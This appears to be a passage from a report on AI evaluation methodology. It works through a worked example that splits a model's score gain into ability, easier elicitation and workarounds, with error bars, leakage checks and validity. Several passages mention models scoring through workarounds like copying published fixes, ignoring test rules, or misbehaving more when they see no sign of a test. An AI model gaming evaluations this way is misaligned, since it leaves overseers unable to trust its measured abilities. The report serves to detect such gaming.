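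Tests of resistance to retraining cover only the methods someone tried, and a better method might recover more knowledge. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can also still cause harm if it gets that knowledge elsewhere. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Whether it is enough to suppress knowledge without removing it depends on who has the model. If users can reach the model only through a company's service and can't fine-tune it, hidden knowledge is a risk mainly when a clever prompt brings it out. Once a company publishes the parameters, anyone with the right data can retrain the model.

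## A worked evaluation that separates the explanations

Suppose a developer's old model repairs 60 of 100 faulty programs and its new model repairs 80. The new model may have more ability, its ability may be easier to elicit, or it may use more workarounds. Transcripts, sealed reruns and elicitation each provide part of the answer, and an evaluator can combine them by testing both models on the same tasks in three conditions. The stroke Roundtable similarly pairs an everyday task with tests that prevent compensation.

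### Deciding what the test is for

The evaluator must first write down which ability the test should measure. Many benchmark developers do this badly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured it. Bean and colleagues recommend a precise definition that also states what it leaves out. For the repair test, the definition might be "diagnosing and repairing a fault that has no published fix, given the project's code and documentation".

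This definition determines what to seal. The model is allowed to read the documentation but not to copy a published fix, so the sealed harness should include an offline copy of the documentation. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline, but in its hacking evaluations it lets models install software packages and visit selected sites, because it had seen models use the internet for legitimate purposes.

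CAISI also recommends that the prompt state all the rules the evaluator will enforce, and no others. One of its own prompts forbade models from looking up any further information about a software flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the software's source code. A model that obeyed the rule would have been at a disadvantage against one that ignored it.

### Three conditions

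- **Standard.** The model works in the developer's usual harness, with any workarounds still open.
- **Sealed.** The evaluator closes the known workarounds and changes nothing else.
- **Elicited.** The workarounds stay closed, and the evaluator tries to bring out the best performance each model is capable of.

Equal elicitation means putting equal effort into each model, which may lead to different prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends always grading models in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. The evaluator could give both models the same number of engineering hours, demonstrations, tokens and attempts.

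The engineers must tune the prompts on tasks outside the final evaluation, or they may fit the prompts to the test. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. At that ratio, 100 final tasks would require between 333 and 500 tasks in total. An evaluator with a very large set of tasks could use a smaller share for tuning. The guidance does not formally cover agents, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

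### Dividing the rise

Two differences are useful for each model:

elicitation shortfall = elicited score − sealed score

workaround gap = standard score − sealed score

The workaround gap is the same subtraction that Shao and colleagues use to measure how far a workaround inflates a score. Rearranging the two definitions gives

standard score = elicited score − elicitation shortfall + workaround gap

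This holds for both models, so subtracting the old model's equation from the new one's gives

change in standard score = change in elicited score + reduction in shortfall + growth in workaround gap

The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| | Old model | New model | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 60 | 80 | 20 in total |
| Sealed score | 58 | 68 | – |
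| Elicited score | 64 | 70 | 6 from ability |
| Elicitation shortfall | 6 | 2 | 4 from easier access |
| Workaround gap | 2 | 12 | 10 from workarounds |

Half of the rise comes from workarounds. A sealed rerun without further elicitation would show a rise of 10 points, from 58 to 68. Four of those points reflect easier access, because the old model could already have scored 64 with better prompts or more attempts. An evaluator who saw only the sealed rerun might credit all 10 points to new ability.

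The equation holds for any six scores because it only adds and subtracts them. Calling the 6 points "ability" requires further assumptions, mainly that the seal closed every workaround and that the elicitation worked equally well on both models.

### Six points could be luck

The 100 tasks are a sample of all the faults the evaluator could have chosen, and another hundred would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score p on n separate tasks that a model either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

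standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 61% to 79%. If the two models had taken separate sets of 100 tasks, the difference between their elicited scores would have a standard error of 6.6 points, and the interval for the 6-point gain would run from −7 to 19 points.

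Testing both models on the same tasks (pairing) reduces this error because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose the new model repairs 14 programs that the old one could not, but fails on 8 that the old one repaired. The standard error is then about 4.7 points and the interval runs from −3 to 15, which still includes zero. If the new model had gained 6 tasks and lost none, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the gain would be fairly convincing. Evaluators should therefore publish gains and losses separately.

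The 20-point rise in the standard score is more than three standard errors even without pairing, so the evaluator can be confident that the score rose. The division into 6, 4 and 10 is much less certain. An error in one score can also distort two of these figures at once. If the new model was unlucky in the sealed run and should have scored 70 instead of 68, easier access accounts for 6 points rather than 4, and workarounds for 8 rather than 10.

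Increasing the number of tasks to about 470 would give the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points, if gains and losses stayed in the same proportions. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 960 tasks per model. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and one has fewer than 100.

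Evaluators can also run each task several times and average the results. In Miller's 198-question example, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited repetition would leave it at about 6.6, because repetition can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers is usually larger than variation from the choice of questions, so averaging is often worth the extra runs.

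The necessary calculation also depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider population. A claim that the new model has become better at repairing programs requires a calculation for the wider population.

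These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If many come from the same software project, a model that understands the project may pass most of them, and the true standard error is larger than the formulas give. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

A useful check is to compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, in which the correct answer is no change. The evaluator could run the old model twice in all three conditions and treat the second set of scores as a new model's. If the calculation attributed 5 points to new ability, the 6 points in the real comparison would not be reliable. Such checks are rare, and Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or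 statistical tests to compare results.

### When the division is wrong

Even with thousands of tasks, the three figures could mislead. The next table shows how four problems would change them, again with invented numbers.

| Problem | Example | Ability | Easier access | Workarounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The scores mean what they seem to | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| The seal removes honest tools | Documentation would have added 5 points to the new model's sealed and elicited scores | 11 | 4 | 5 |
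| Elicitation teaches | Fine-tuning taught the old model 3 points' worth of new skill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| An unknown workaround remains | The new model remembered 4 published fixes in both sealed conditions | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Elicitation and workarounds interact | Better prompts also make the new model better at finding published fixes | 6 | −1 | 15 |

The last row requires a fourth condition, in which the evaluator elicits the best performance with the workarounds open. The old model scores 67 in this condition and the new one scores 88. The workaround gap is the difference between each model's two elicited scores, 3 points for the old model and 18 for the new one. Ability still accounts for 6 points, but how the other 14 are divided depends on whether the evaluator closes the workarounds before or after improving the prompts. Either order is valid, so the evaluator should report both results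 if they differ much.

Transcripts help show whether the sealed condition removed legitimate tools. If the new model solves 15 tasks in the standard condition that it fails in the sealed one, the evaluator can read the transcripts of those 15 successful runs. If the model copied the fix in 14 of them, it was using a workaround, but if it mostly consulted the manual, the sealed condition took away a legitimate tool.

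In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) also suggest reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may reveal an unexpected shortcut. They found that searching for phrases such as "sorry" misses some refusals. In the three-condition design, those refusals would be part of the elicitation shortfall if better prompts could overcome them.

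Using an AI judge to read the transcripts adds another source of error, because the result can depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been in two applications. More data does not solve this if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of it.

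Remembered fixes may leave no trace in a transcript. One way to look for their effect is to remove credit for test questions that leaked before the evaluation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this for four models that had not yet had their final training. It reports that the average score of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. But its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 100% to 3.7%. Giving no credit for leaked questions probably understates the model's real ability, as with the retrieved fixes in Cursor's audit.

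Held-out tasks, such as bugs newer than both models' training, are a better test because the model has a fair chance to solve them. The evaluator should give them to both models in case they are harder than the original tasks. If the old model's elicited score falls from 64 to 60 and the new model's from 70 to 62, the gain shrinks from 6 points to 2. The other 4 points may have come from memory, although with 100 tasks a change of this size could easily be due to chance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images and text.

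A different repair benchmark would provide another check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should broadly agree with each other and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. If the new model improves on one set of repairs but on no other, the improvement is probably specific to that set.

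### Publishing enough to check the result

Other evaluators can check the division only if they know how each condition worked. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and measure combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with.

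Unstated settings can hide a difference between two conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which to use. For the repair test, the evaluator should publish all six scores, the tasks gained and lost, the prompts and budgets, and exactly what the seal blocked. Publishing some transcripts would also help, as long as the held-out tasks stay private.

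### Matching the evidence to the claim

Even a perfect division would be evidence only about the kind of task tested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues that separates construct validity from content validity (whether a test covers all the relevant aspects of an ability) and external validity (whether its results hold in other settings). The three conditions mainly improve construct validity. If all 100 programs are short and written in Python, the test covers too little to support a claim about software repair as a whole.

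*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", which sets out the evidence for each important claim separately so that strong evidence for one doesn't obscure weak evidence for another. When several explanations remain credible, the paper recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each. A company that can use published fixes at work might buy the new model whether its ability rose by 0 points or 12. A developer that has promised extra safeguards once the elicited score reaches 75% can't ignore the uncertainty, because the interval around 70% extends to 79%, above the threshold.

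Claims of lasting safety are different because they often depend on showing that behaviour does not change, and a small test may miss a real difference. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how large a change would be acceptable and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests for this. Suppose the limit is a 1-point rise in misconduct when a model sees no sign of a test. A measured rise of 0.5 points with an interval from −2 to 3 would not support the claim, because the true rise could be 3 points.

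| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence in the repair example |
|---|---|---|
| The model is useful to a particular user | Results with the tools and tasks the user will have, plus checks for harmful side effects | The standard score of 80, if published fixes will be available at work |
| The model could be dangerous | The best result by any realistic route, with strong elicitation and as many attempts as an attacker could make | For a harmful task with the same scores, 88 with elicitation and open workarounds |
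| Ability has increased | A paired gain in the elicited score that is larger than the noise and also appears on held-out tasks | A gain of 6 points, with an interval from −3 to 15, so not yet enough |
| Safer behaviour will last | Good behaviour in realistic situations unlike the training, with and without signs of a test, and after any further training; for removed knowledge, a retraining test | None, because these scores measure only repairs |
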